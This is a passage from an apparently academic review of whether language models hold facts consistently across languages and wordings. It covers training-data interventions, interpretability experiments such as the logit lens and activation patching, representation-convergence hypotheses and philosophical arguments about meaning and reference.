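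Liu and colleagues also conclude that much of the transfer happens early, because in Arabic, Greek and Korean the model could answer over 60% of the exceptions within the first 20,000 of 400,000 training steps. This shows when the model learned those facts, but not whether it learned them through transfer or directly. The differences between languages are more informative. The model stopped improving early in Greek, although Greek is related to English, while it kept improving in Turkish, which is unrelated but uses the Latin alphabet. This matches what Bandarkar and colleagues found in finished models.

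### Removing facts from the training text

A more direct test is to remove a fact from the training text in one language and check whether the model still gets it right in that language. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a 572-million-weight model trained on English and continued training it on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. They prepared several versions of the Persian text, each missing different sentences about the subjects of 500 facts.

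Each question had five possible answers, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The wrong answers were chosen to be plausible. For an Iranian's place of birth, for example, they were other large Iranian cities. The last two columns of the table divide the facts by whether the same model chose the right answer in English.

| Persian training text | Right in Persian | Right in Persian, if right in English | Right in Persian, if wrong in English |
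|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Complete | 46.6% | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| Without random sentences | 47.2% | 61.6% | 30.1% |
| Without sentences naming both subject and answer | 40.0% | 48.9% | 30.1% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 32.4% | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| Those sentences replaced with neutral ones | 28.0% | 35.6% | 19.7% |

Removing every sentence that named a subject took out 8.5% of the text and lowered accuracy by 14 points. Removing a similar amount of text at random had no such effect, so the missing facts, rather than the smaller corpus, caused the drop. The model retained much more knowledge when only the sentences naming both subject and answer were deleted, presumably because it could still connect a subject in one sentence with an answer in the next.

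The best evidence of transfer is in the row where no sentence named the subject. The model was right in Persian on 39.9% of the facts it got right in English and 24.4% of those it got wrong in English. That gap is 15.5 points, compared with 3.4 before the model had seen any Persian, so it probably isn't just because some facts are easier than others in any language. Some English knowledge therefore seems to have become available in Persian, although most did not.

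The 39.9% could understate transfer for two reasons. First, the model was right on 51.6% of the English questions, but if it guessed evenly whenever it didn't know, nearly a quarter of those right answers were luck, and it had no English knowledge of those facts to transfer. Second, the model had never seen the subject's name in Persian script, so it may have failed because it didn't recognise the name, as in Bandarkar and colleagues' experiments with names. Oji and colleagues tried to deal with this second problem by replacing the deleted sentences with neutral ones that kept the name. Accuracy fell when the test used statements but rose slightly when it used questions, so the result was inconclusive.

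Transfer also depended on how often a subject appeared in the English corpus. When a subject appeared fewer than 1,000 times, the model did little better in Persian than it had before it learned the language. For subjects that appeared 100,000 to 10 million times, it was right in Persian on 46% to 51% of the facts it got right in English.

The 25.0% transfer rate for facts about Iranian and other Persian-related subjects is almost meaningless, though it seems lower than the 41.5% for facts about globally known ones. The model was right in English on only 21.1% of the 114 Persian-related facts, which is what guessing would produce. The 25.0% is therefore 6 correct answers out of 24, and the model may never have known most of those 24 facts in English. The comparison is better evidence of how rarely Persian-related subjects appeared in the English corpus, where the typical one appeared 284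 times and the typical global one 196,000 times.

These results are compatible with a CL_eq near zero. If each English exposure helps the model answer a Persian question only a tiny amount, a thousand exposures will have no visible effect, but several hundred thousand might.

### Do larger models share more?

According to Gaber and colleagues, Li and colleagues (2024) found that gaps in knowledge between languages narrow as models grow, and concluded that large models align their languages without help. Gaber and colleagues disagree and suggest that the earlier result comes from measuring accuracy without accounting for how easily a model learns in general.

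The objection is reasonable because a gap in accuracy can close without any transfer. Suppose a fact appears 1,000 times in English and 20 times in Arabic. A small model that needs 100 exposures to learn a fact will know it only in English. A larger model that needs 10 will know it in both languages, but it will have learned the Arabic version entirely from Arabic text. CL_eq separates this case from transfer by comparing the effects of foreign and native exposures within the same model.

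But the new evidence on scale is limited to two sizes, with one run of each model, and the larger models also trained on about twenty times as much text. The English–Arabic score rose from 0.9% to 5.9% between the two sizes, which could be noise. With the curve instead of the straight line, it fell from 0.15% to 0.09%. Word-wise translation scored about the same at both sizes, and the clones stayed near zero. These results don't support the idea that size removes the barrier, but they don't rule out a modest improvement, particularly above 7 billion weights.

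Commercial models are much larger, and the best of those that Goldman and colleagues tested transferred most of the facts they had learned in one language to another. Those results can't be compared with CL_eq, because they measure whether a model has learned a fact, not how much each exposure contributed. Nobody outside the companies knows how often those facts appeared in each language in the training data. Oji and colleagues did control this, but they tested only one model size.

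The mix of languages may also explain part of the disagreement. Schäfer and colleagues found that larger models gained more from an unequal mix of clones. At about 300 million weights, a model trained on a 90/10 split did better in both clones than one trained on an equal split. Gaber and colleagues trained all their models on equal splits, where clones share least. Measuring CL_eq in models of several sizes trained on mostly English text would test whether scale helps under conditions developers often use.

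## Is there one internal representation behind different wordings?

A model that answers a question correctly in both English and Chinese may have learned the fact separately in each language, or it may turn both questions into nearly the same internal state and find the answer from there. The outputs would look the same either way, so researchers have examined the numbers that models compute between reading a prompt and choosing a token. Within one model, translations of simple text produce similar states, and altering those states changes what the model writes in several languages. But similar states don't guarantee consistent answers, and it is much less certain that separately trained models share a representation.

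### Looking inside a model

A transformer replaces each token with an embedding and passes this vector through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to it:

*h*ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ = *h*ᵢ⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾ + *f*ⱼ(*h*₁⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾, …, *h*ᵢ⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾)

Here *h*ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is the hidden state of token *i* after layer *j*, and *f*ⱼ is what the layer computes from the states of that token and all earlier ones. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by how well the token's output embedding matches the hidden state, then converts the scores into probabilities.

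Researchers can compare the hidden states of two translations at the same layer, usually by cosine similarity. Raw similarities are hard to interpret in a space with thousands of dimensions, so researchers subtract the average similarity between mismatched sentences.

Researchers can also read a hidden state as words using the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to a state from an earlier layer. This gives every token a probability, as if the model had stopped at that layer. The method reveals only the part of the state that resembles output tokens.

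Unlike the other two methods, activation patching shows whether the model uses what the researcher finds. The researcher runs the model on two prompts and copies a hidden state from the first run into the second. If the output changes, the copied state must contain information that later layers use.

### Translations inside one model

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a model maps different languages, code and images into a shared space, processes them there and converts the result into the required form. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one region of the brain integrates information from the different senses.

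Researchers compared hidden states from four language models for 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences. Llama 2 and Llama 3 were trained mostly on English, Baichuan 2 mostly on Chinese, and BLOOM on a more even mixture. In all four models, a sentence and its translation had more similar hidden states than mismatched sentences did, most clearly in the middle layers.

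Random mismatched sentences are a weak baseline, as are the unrelated requests in *Artificial Hivemind*, because a pair of sentences can beat them just by sharing a topic. Another, stricter experiment by Wu and colleagues paired sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with a formal notation for who did what to whom, then swapped the two names in the notation, which changed the meaning but not the words. The sentence was still closer to the correct notation than to the swapped one, except in BLOOM, which did little better than chance.

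The similarity also extended beyond translation. The state for "5+3" was closer to the state for "two plus six" than to those for sums with other values. In Frege's terms, the two expressions have different senses but the same reference.

To test whether models use the shared space, Wu and colleagues subtracted Llama 3's hidden state for "Bad" from its state for "Good". They then added a scaled version of this difference to the model's hidden states as it continued Spanish and Chinese texts. The continuations became more positive, and differences computed from English words worked about as well as those from Spanish or Chinese words. But sentiment is a broad property, and a model could represent it the same way across languages without doing so for facts.

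### Do models translate into English?

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used the logit lens on Llama 2, whose training text was almost 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word "fleur" for the model to translate.

In the largest version, with 70 billion weights, the lens showed nearly equal probabilities for all tokens in the first 40 of 80 layers. In layers 41 to 70, the English word "flower" was more probable than its Chinese equivalent. The Chinese word became more probable only in the last ten layers. The two smaller versions followed a similar pattern.

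When Llama 2 translates French into Chinese, its middle layers may represent a concept that lies closer to the English word than to the Chinese one. Wendler and colleagues prefer this explanation to the idea that the model translates into English first. The logit lens can only display tokens, so it would show "flower" in either case. The researchers found that most of the hidden state in these layers pointed away from the output tokens and therefore contained information the lens could not display.

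Wu and colleagues' results support this explanation. In Baichuan 2, the internal states in the middle layers were closer to Chinese tokens even when the input was English. In BLOOM, no language dominated, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols without a clear meaning, yet translations still had similar internal states. English therefore doesn't seem necessary for a model to represent translations similarly.

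Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), largely the team behind Wendler's earlier study, used patching in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. They gave Llama 2 7B one prompt that asked it to translate the German word for "book" into Italian and another that asked it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They then copied the last token's hidden state from the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

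| Layer copied | Most probable output |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

The output language changed at an earlier layer than the concept, so the model seems to determine the language first and to represent the two at least partly separately. But this result would also fit a model with a different representation of "book" for each language and a separate method of translating between each pair of languages.

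To separate these possibilities, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for a concept over prompts in five input languages. With this average, the model gave the concept's Chinese translation a higher probability than it did with a state copied from a single prompt. If each language had its own incompatible representation, averaging should have garbled the concept. The researchers found the same improvement in several other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23, a model trained specifically to be multilingual.

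This is good evidence that a model can use one representation of a simple concept in several languages. It doesn't show that the model has a shared store of facts about that concept. The experiment used common words such as "book" and "lemon", and translation depends directly on links between languages. Factual recall may also work differently. Dumas and colleagues found that the output language appeared before the concept in translation, but they cite a study of recall by Fierro and colleagues (2025) that found the reverse order.

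### The same question in three languages

In a 2025 study, Anthropic researchers asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They broke down the model's activity into features, patterns that can often be matched to a recognisable concept. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active in all three languages. Together, these features activated a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question.

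The researchers also replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in each language. But they had to make the new features six times as strong as they were in that prompt, so the features they identified may be only part of the mechanism.

In a comparison of translated paragraphs, the overlap in active features was highest in the middle layers and greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different alphabets. This supports the view that larger models share more between languages, but the comparison covers only two models and measures shared features rather than shared facts. English also kept a special role, since the multilingual features often had stronger direct links to English output words than to French or Chinese ones.

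### When the names don't match

In Bandarkar and colleagues' experiments, failure to recognise names seemed to explain part of the gap between scripts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how far consistency depends on matching names across languages in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*. They used 12 models and 2,619 facts from KLAR in 17 languages (136 language pairs).

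For each fact and pair of languages, the models had to translate the names of the subject and the answer in both directions. Liu and colleagues called the fact aligned if at least one of the four translations was correct. They called it consistent only if the model also answered the factual question correctly in both languages, so matching wrong answers didn't count.

In every model, fewer than 10% of the non-aligned facts were consistent, though alignment did not guarantee consistency. Gemma 3 12B aligned over 99% of the cases but was consistent on only 64%, so in about 35% of all cases it translated at least one of the names and was still inconsistent.

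The finding about non-aligned facts is less decisive than it sounds. They account for only about 1,000 of Gemma 3 12B's 356,184 cases. They account for 41% of OLMo 2 1B's cases, but that model was consistent on only 12% of its cases overall. A model that can't translate any of the names may also know little about the subject or the language. The translation test also overlaps with the question itself, because both require the model to produce the answer's name.

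Liu and colleagues therefore changed the prompt, either replacing the subject's name with its English form or adding the English form in brackets after the original. In the table, accuracy is the average share of questions answered correctly. Consistency is the share of facts answered correctly in both languages among those answered correctly in at least one.

| Model | Accuracy: original, replaced, added | Consistency: original, replaced, added |
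|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 73%, 75%, 76% | 78%, 81%, 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71%, 75%, 76% | 74%, 80%, 82% |
| Qwen3 8B | 65%, 68%, 69% | 67%, 71%, 73% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 43%, 54%, 56% | 39%, 52%, 55% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 27%, 28%, 31% | 27%, 24%, 28% |

Adding the English name worked better than replacing the original. The gains were largest for OLMo 2 13B, as expected of a capable model that was trained mainly on English text and has trouble linking foreign names to facts it has learned. The smallest OLMo 2 model gained little, perhaps because it had learned fewer facts.

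Much of the improvement in consistency could follow from higher accuracy. If a model's answers in two languages were independent, raising accuracy from 43% to 56% would raise this consistency score by 12 points, from 27% to 39%. OLMo 2 13B's score rose by 16 points, only slightly more. The intervention shows that models fail to retrieve some facts because they don't recognise the names, but most of the inconsistency in the stronger models remained.

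Liu and colleagues also applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 13B. With the English name in the prompt, the correct answer ranked higher in the input language and in six other languages, particularly in later layers. The researchers interpret this as better alignment between languages, but the ranks might have improved only because the English name made the model more likely to recall the answer.

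### A bottleneck between layers

A model's predictions for two prompts may diverge in later layers even when the prompts start with similar internal states. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) traced this in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* by taking English statements such as "Paris is the capital of" and replacing only the subject's name with its equivalent in one of 52 other languages. They used RankC to compare the two versions' most probable continuations at each layer.

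Consistency didn't rise steadily through the network. In Llama 3 with 1 billion weights, it kept falling when the name was in a language unlike English, such as Arabic or Tamil. In the 8-billion version, it recovered from the middle layers onward but met a bottleneck in the last layer. In XLM-R and mT0, the gap in consistency between similar and dissimilar languages narrowed at some layer and then widened again.

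Ai and colleagues also measured how similar the hidden states were, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). This score compares the pattern of similarities among a set of inputs in one space with the pattern among the matching inputs in another. CKA and consistency changed differently across the layers, and increasing model size could raise CKA with little gain in consistency. They suggest that similar states may be necessary for consistent answers but aren't sufficient.

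Their patching experiment copied activations from the all-English version into selected neurons while the model processed the version with the foreign name. These neurons were in the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes each token's state separately. Consistency improved only in the larger XLM-R and mT0 models and the smaller Llama 3 model. Copying English activations should almost automatically push the output towards the English answer, so the failures are more informative than the successes. In the models that didn't improve, the chosen neurons evidently don't control enough of the answer.

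Changing the training worked better. XLM-R became more consistent, especially for languages in non-Latin scripts, after training that either matched words across languages or mixed languages within a text (code-switching). Both methods eased the bottleneck from the middle layers onward. Code-switching barely helped transfer Gaber and colleagues' invented facts from Arabic to English, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, because XLM-R only had to recognise a foreign name for something it may already have known about in English.

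A model can also fail at the end of the process. Ai and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that models could recall a correct answer in an English-like form in their middle layers and then fail to convert it into the output language. An English name in the prompt may help a model recall such an answer but wouldn't necessarily help it express the answer in the output language.

### Do separate models converge on the same representation?

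All these experiments compare states within one model, where the same layers process every language. Separate models don't share layers, but in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They argue that images and texts are both partial records of the same world, so models that learn enough from either should come to represent it similarly. They expect larger models and more varied data to drive this convergence.

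Huh and colleagues mainly measure agreement between models by mutual *k*-nearest neighbours. A researcher gives two models matching inputs, such as photographs and their captions, and finds each input's *k* nearest neighbours in each model. The score is the average share of these neighbours that the models have in common. With 1,000 inputs and *k* = 10, two unrelated spaces would score about 0.01, and models that share three neighbours out of ten would score 0.3. Huh and colleagues found that this agreement tends to increase with the models' capability.

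The finding depends on the measure. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that Huh and colleagues found only "a very weak trend" when they used CKA.

A more serious objection, from Gröger and colleagues in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), is that similarity scores can rise just because models are larger. When they corrected the scores for this, most of the apparent convergence in the overall shape of the models' representation spaces disappeared. The models still tended to place the same inputs near each other, but not at the same distances.

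*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) partly restores the original claim. It reports that vision and language models also share the links that connect inputs across the whole space, and that this similarity remains after calibration and generally grows with model size. On this account, models converge on which inputs are related but not on the distances between them.

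Researchers also disagree about what convergence would mean. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that separately trained models can have similar structure but objects to explaining the similarity by a "statistical model of reality", arguing that such a model isn't itself a representation, so representations can't converge to it. The measurements don't settle the disagreement, because models could also become alike by learning from data with similar regularities.

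### Why the same shape doesn't mean the same facts

Two models can arrange concepts in the same shape but place them at different coordinates. Suppose one model represents Morocco as (1, 0) and Kenya as (0, 1). Another has the same arrangement rotated by 90°, with Morocco at (0, 1) and Kenya at (−1, 0). Rotation preserves every length and angle, so the two models have the same geometry. But the first model's vector for Kenya would represent Morocco if copied into the second.

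A researcher who knows the rotation can correct for it. Wu and colleagues note that comparing separate models therefore usually requires a transformation to align their spaces, while a single model can use one space for several languages without one. Misalignment can still occur inside a single model, as it did with the cloned copies of English, whose embeddings matched much better after a linear transformation.

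*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes a stricter test called model stitching. The researcher connects the early layers of one model to the later layers of another and checks whether the combined model still works. If it does, the second model can use the first one's internal states, which a similar shape in the two models' representations doesn't establish on its own.

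Even perfectly matched neighbours wouldn't guarantee that two models give the same facts. Suppose that the three nearest neighbours of Morocco in both models are Rabat, Marrakesh and Casablanca. With *k* = 3, the models get a perfect score for Morocco because the measure ignores the order of the neighbours. But Rabat may be the closest in one model and Marrakesh in the other, and the later layers may turn that difference into different answers about the capital. A single wrong fact would also hardly affect an average over thousands of inputs. The *PolyPythias* runs often chose different answers to the same question even though they were trained on identical documents.

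## What does consistency show about what a model has learned?

Researchers often treat consistency as a test of understanding. They infer that a model has learned a fact if its answer stays the same when someone rewords the question, and that it has learned wordings instead of facts if the answer changes. A changed answer supports a weaker version of that conclusion once an experiment has ruled out noise and bad translations. Inferring understanding from matching answers is less reliable, because a model can give them without connecting the wordings at all.

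### From inconsistent answers to knowledge tied to wording

The argument from inconsistency has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who grasps a content gives the same answer whatever wording expresses it.
2. The model gives different answers to different wordings of the same content.
3. The model's knowledge is therefore tied to particular wordings.

Ohmer and colleagues draw this kind of conclusion from their tests of GPT-3.5. They hold that different expressions share a meaning through their connection to the same thing in the world, as "morning star" and "evening star" do through Venus. A model trained on text has no direct access to such things, so they tested whether it had connected the expressions anyway. Their standard is a colleague fluent in French and English, who should judge a simple statement the same way in either language.

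Sampling noise can make premise 2 fail, but the same-input baseline controls for it. On the questions about downhill skiing medals, paraphrasing lowered GPT-3.5's consistency far below that baseline, so noise can't explain the result.

The premise can also fail because the two versions differ in content. Having GPT-3.5 write the new versions doesn't rule this out, since a model might produce a good translation and still misread it afterwards. Asking the model whether the two versions mean the same, and dropping the pairs it rejects, would be a more direct check. Still, a translation's quality score was at most weakly correlated with the consistency of the answers (−0.06 on XNLI, the entailment test, and no higher than 0.21 on any other test).

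Even if both premises hold, the conclusion may not follow, because the model may have stored the fact but failed to retrieve it. Calderon and colleagues found many such failures in strong commercial models, which often recovered the fact when they could reason first. In such cases, the model's access to the fact depends on wording, but whether the fact is stored may not. Storage seems to have been the problem with the invented biographies, because the model had linked employers to the surrounding text instead of the person's name. Inconsistent answers alone don't show whether storage or retrieval failed.

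Another result from Ohmer and colleagues connects inconsistency to the training data more directly. They asked GPT-3.5 for the birth years of 930 writers and the headquarters of 500 companies, divided equally among countries where English, German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish are spoken. If the model learned each fact mainly in the language in which it is most often written about, it should do better when the language of the question matches the country. It did in every case except Italian writers. For Dutch writers, accuracy in Dutch was almost 4 percentage points above the average for all five languages. Neither noise nor poor translation would predict this pattern. But the effect is small, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each fact appeared in each language.

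### Are people any more consistent?

People don't always satisfy premise 1 either. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked participants to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When told that one programme would save 200 of them, 72% preferred it to a gamble. In another group, told that 400 would die under the same programme, only 22% preferred it. Both groups presumably understood what they read, but the shift of emphasis was enough to change which option most people chose. Recalling a fact may be less sensitive to wording than choosing between risks.

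Ohmer and colleagues cite studies of bilinguals and second-language learners, which suggest that people store the words of their two languages separately but link them to shared meanings. Young children will accept two names for one object if the names come from different languages, but not if they come from the same one. Translations therefore seem to be closer to each other in the mind than synonyms. If anything, GPT-3.5 showed the opposite tendency, as it was more consistent across English paraphrases than across translations.

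This evidence concerns how people organise vocabulary, not how often their answers match. Ohmer and colleagues did not ask people their questions. Someone with a vague memory of the 1976 Winter Olympics might well name one skier today and another next week. A fair comparison would ask the same people both versions of each question some weeks apart, and repeat other questions unchanged as a baseline.

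Premise 1 is more plausible if it applies only to someone who firmly knows a short fact and understands both wordings. The argument then supports the narrower conclusion that wording affects the model's answer even when it doesn't change the right answer. The skiing questions provide good evidence for this, but they don't establish that the model has no grasp of the content.

### Should paraphrases be equally probable?

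The objection that two wordings may differ in content is also central to a 2026 dispute about the probabilities models assign to text. Researchers sometimes compare how well models predict translations of the same text to find out which languages are harder to model, and they assume the comparison is fair because the meaning is the same. Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026), in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, tested this assumption with paraphrases. They reasoned that if the scores reflected meaning, paraphrases in one language should score about the same.

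The study used about 2,000 English news sentences, each with four German versions. Two were separate translations, and the other two were rewritten as heavily as possible without changing the meaning. Small models trained on the proceedings of the European Parliament scored each sentence by its average surprisal per token. A sentence counted as inconsistent if the English score fell between the lowest and highest German scores, because the choice of German version would decide which language looked easier.

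This happened for 47% of the sentences with separate English and German models, and for 51% with one multilingual model. If the five scores had been in random order, it would have happened for 60%. Averaging over the whole collection didn't remove the problem. German looked easier than English in each of the four original German sets, with averages between 6.43 and 6.64, compared with 6.91 for English. When Poelman and de Lhoneux collected the hardest German version of every sentence, the German average rose to 7.23 and English looked easier.

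*Apples to Apples?* (2026) objects that paraphrases often differ in the information they carry. Its example is "Do you know how to play chess?" and "Can you play chess?" The first question is about whether someone knows the rules, but the second can also be about whether they have a board or whether playing is acceptable at that moment. Someone who knows the rules but has no board could answer yes to the first and no to the second without being inconsistent.

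The researchers reran the test using only the two separate German translations and measured the total surprisal of each sentence instead of the average per token. English was easier to predict every time, even when compared with the lower-scoring German translation of each sentence. The ranking was unstable with 100 sentences or fewer and settled at around 500. But they acknowledge that including the heavily reworded versions could have changed the result, so the experiment supports comparing languages on ordinary translations but does not overturn the original finding.

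Poelman and de Lhoneux say that if the scores measured meaning, paraphrases would receive similar probabilities. Because paraphrases don't, they argue that the scores don't measure meaning. *Apples to Apples?* wrongly presents this prediction as something they assume, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to.

Perfect synonyms wouldn't need equal probabilities either. The probability of a particular answer is

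*P*(*wording*) = *P*(*meaning*) × *P*(*wording* | *meaning*)

Unequal probabilities for paraphrases are not evidence that a model's knowledge is inconsistent. Suppose a model has a 0.9 probability of answering that Rabat is the capital of Morocco. It uses the sentence "Rabat is the capital of Morocco" for 80% of those answers and "Morocco has Rabat as its capital" for 1%. The two sentences then have probabilities of 0.72 and 0.009, an 80-fold difference that reflects only how people usually phrase the fact. Different answers to two questions can be evidence of inconsistent knowledge if the questions ask for the same thing.

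### From consistent answers to one shared grasp

The opposite argument is that a model that gives the same answer in every wording probably has a single grasp of the content, because that best explains its consistency. Wahle similarly suggests that a model's ability to restate a meaning in various forms "indicates a level of semantic representation". He compares this to how people in conversation show that they have understood a point by putting it in their own words, a practice he traces back to Socrates.

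Wahle also describes ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that shows why this is weaker evidence in a machine. ELIZA mostly turned users' statements back into questions, yet its creator's secretary reportedly came to believe that she was having meaningful discussions with it. Modern language models do far more, but ELIZA shows that a system can reword a sentence without knowing much about its subject.

The main difficulty is that a model may have learned the answer separately in each wording. A model that read a fact 1,000 times in each copy of cloned English would probably answer correctly in both, even though reading it in one copy barely helped the model answer in the other. Ohmer and colleagues say that consistency tests can "primarily provide *negative evidence*", since even a perfectly consistent model could have learned each form independently.

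Agreement is weaker evidence of shared knowledge when accuracy is high. Two models that share nothing, each with 95% accuracy and independent errors, would both be right on about 90% of the questions. That agreement would not be evidence of a common store of knowledge, and the same agreement between two wordings in one model is no better evidence.

Developers can also train a model directly for agreement. A model could memorise the answers to a fixed list of questions in 12 languages and pass any test drawn from that list. In the PolyFact experiments, the training method that most improved consistency in multiple-choice answers barely improved Qwen 2.5's accuracy when the model had to write the answer itself. Testing on new facts and in a different format makes such superficial alignment easier to detect, but it doesn't show how the model stores facts.

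### Why shared mistakes are better evidence

A model that learned a fact separately in English and German can be right in both languages because both sets of training documents contained the truth. It is much less likely to make the same mistake in both. If a model is right on 80% of the questions in each language, each question has ten equally likely wrong answers, and its answers in the two languages are independent, it will be right in both languages on 64% of questions and give the same wrong answer in both on only 0.4%.

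| How the model gets its answers | Same right answer | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| One stored answer for both languages | 80% | 20% |
| Learned separately, errors spread evenly over the ten wrong answers | 64% | 0.4% |
| Learned separately, errors always on one tempting answer | 64% | 4% |
| Learned separately from documents with the same errors | 80% | 20% |

Agreement on a right answer is only 1.25 times as likely when a model has one stored answer as when it learned the answers separately and its errors are scattered. Such agreement is therefore weak evidence for a single stored answer. Agreement on a wrong answer is much stronger evidence because it is 50 times as likely with one stored answer, though the ratio drops to 5 if every question has one especially tempting wrong answer. If the English and German documents contain the same errors, both explanations predict the same answers,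 so shared mistakes can't distinguish between them.

The last case is realistic, because a popular misconception may appear in many languages, and a false statement in an English article will survive a faithful translation into German. To rule this out, researchers would have to search the training text in both languages, which is impossible for most commercial models.

Ohmer and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was always more consistent on questions it had answered correctly in English than on those it had got wrong. This gap was wider when they compared answers to different wordings than when they compared two runs of the same question. They infer that the model learned some of the matching right answers separately for different wordings. That is plausible, but a model with a single store of facts could produce the same pattern. If it held some facts only weakly, it would make more errors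 on them, and a change of wording could more easily change its answer.

The starting results for OLMo 2 on PolyFact more strongly suggest a common cause. The model chose the same wrong answer in all 12 languages for 1.5% of the facts. If a model with the same accuracy chose independently in each language and spread its errors evenly over the three wrong options, it would do this for about four facts in a billion. The matching errors must therefore have a common cause. A single belief shared across the languages is one possible cause, but so are a tempting wrong option, a preference for one answer letter and a misconception in the documents.

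Invented facts avoid most of these problems. Suppose a model is taught an invented fact only in English and then gives it in German. If an otherwise identical model trained without the English documents doesn't, the knowledge must have come from the English text. The near-zero transfer between cloned languages is more informative than any rate of agreement in a deployed model because it rests on this kind of direct comparison rather than an inference about probable causes.

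### Can a model learn meaning from text alone?

These findings often come up in an older debate about whether text is enough to learn meaning. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a model trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning. They imagine an octopus that eavesdrops on messages between two people on land until it can use their words correctly, though it has never seen anything the words describe. If it had to pick out a coconut, knowing how to use the word "coconut" and which other words go with it wouldn't help.

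Consistency can't settle this dispute. The octopus could learn that "coconut" and "fruit of the coconut palm" are interchangeable just by observing how people use the two phrases. It could then answer every question about them in the same way and still be unable to find a coconut, so perfect consistency would be compatible with Bender and Koller's position. Inconsistency wouldn't prove them right either, because a model trained on images as well as text could still answer reworded questions differently. GPT-3.5 is also an imperfect test case because, as Ohmer and colleagues point out, its training included human feedback on its answers, which arguably supplies information about what speakers want as well as what they write.

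In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that a concept gets its meaning largely from its relations to other concepts, a view known as conceptual role theory. They reject the assumption that meaning depends on reference, the link between words and things. "Justice" has no object to point to, and people can think about an "aphid-sized accordion" although none exists. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see or exist only online, because its relation to payment, letters and delivery is what makes it a stamp. People who have these concepts produced the text that models are trained on, so a model may be able to reconstruct some of the relations from it, much as an astronomer can infer gravity from the movements of the moon.

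If a model draws one set of conclusions about a city under its English name and another under its German name, the two names have partly different roles in the model. Ohmer and colleagues argue that researchers comparing a model's concepts with human ones should check whether the model encodes those concepts consistently across different wordings. But both names can still have meaning for the model even if their roles differ. People reasoned well about the morning star and the evening star before astronomers identified them as the same object. Piantadosi and Hill also treat meaning as a matter of degree and say that researchers must look for it in the relations between a model's internal states. A model's answers are only indirect evidence of those relations.

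Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that meaning requires a link between words and things, but argue that a speaker needs very little to have one. They imagine that Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which falsely credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, because his community's use of the name traces back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, the name would refer to nobody. The words in a model's training text have a history of use like that of the name Luke read, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough for the model's own words to refer.

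Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to a linguistic community in the required sense. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that a speaker can borrow a name's reference only by intending to use the name as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated this objection, pointing out that children use names successfully without any clear idea of their speech community. They leave open whether a model could have an equally minimal intention.

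Consistency is almost irrelevant to whether a model refers to anything. Luke refers to Peano even though he is wrong about him, and he would still do so if he gave a different wrong answer tomorrow. Similarly, a model that answers "Rabat" to one wording of a question and "Marrakesh" to another may be referring to two real cities and making one false claim. Researchers can count the two answers as inconsistent without settling whether the model refers to anything, because they only need to know what the words mean to a reader.

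The disagreement is partly about the word "meaning". *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the answer depends on whether meaning is only reference, in Frege's terms, or also includes sense, which a model's representations could arguably carry. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) considers a further kind, the meaning a speaker intends, as when someone mentions a stone slab to have it brought to them. Consistency tests on capitals and medals barely test for intended meaning. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a 2022 survey found researchers in the field about evenly split on whether a model trained on text alone could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

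*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* suggests that the octopus might work out what words refer to if it had learned the structure of the language. Researchers can map the vectors that language models assign to words onto those of vision models accurately enough to retrieve the matching visual concepts. The octopus would still need some visual representations to map onto, so the result is better evidence that text preserves much of the structure of the world than that text alone is enough to learn what words refer to.

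### What each finding supports

The table assumes that the researchers measured agreement in meaning and checked a sample by hand.

| Finding | Reasonable conclusion | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Answers vary no more between wordings than between identical inputs | This test found no effect of wording | Whether other questions or rewordings would reveal one |
| Answers vary more between wordings than between identical inputs, and the questions are equivalent | Wording affects which answer the model gives | Whether the model stored the fact separately or failed to retrieve it |
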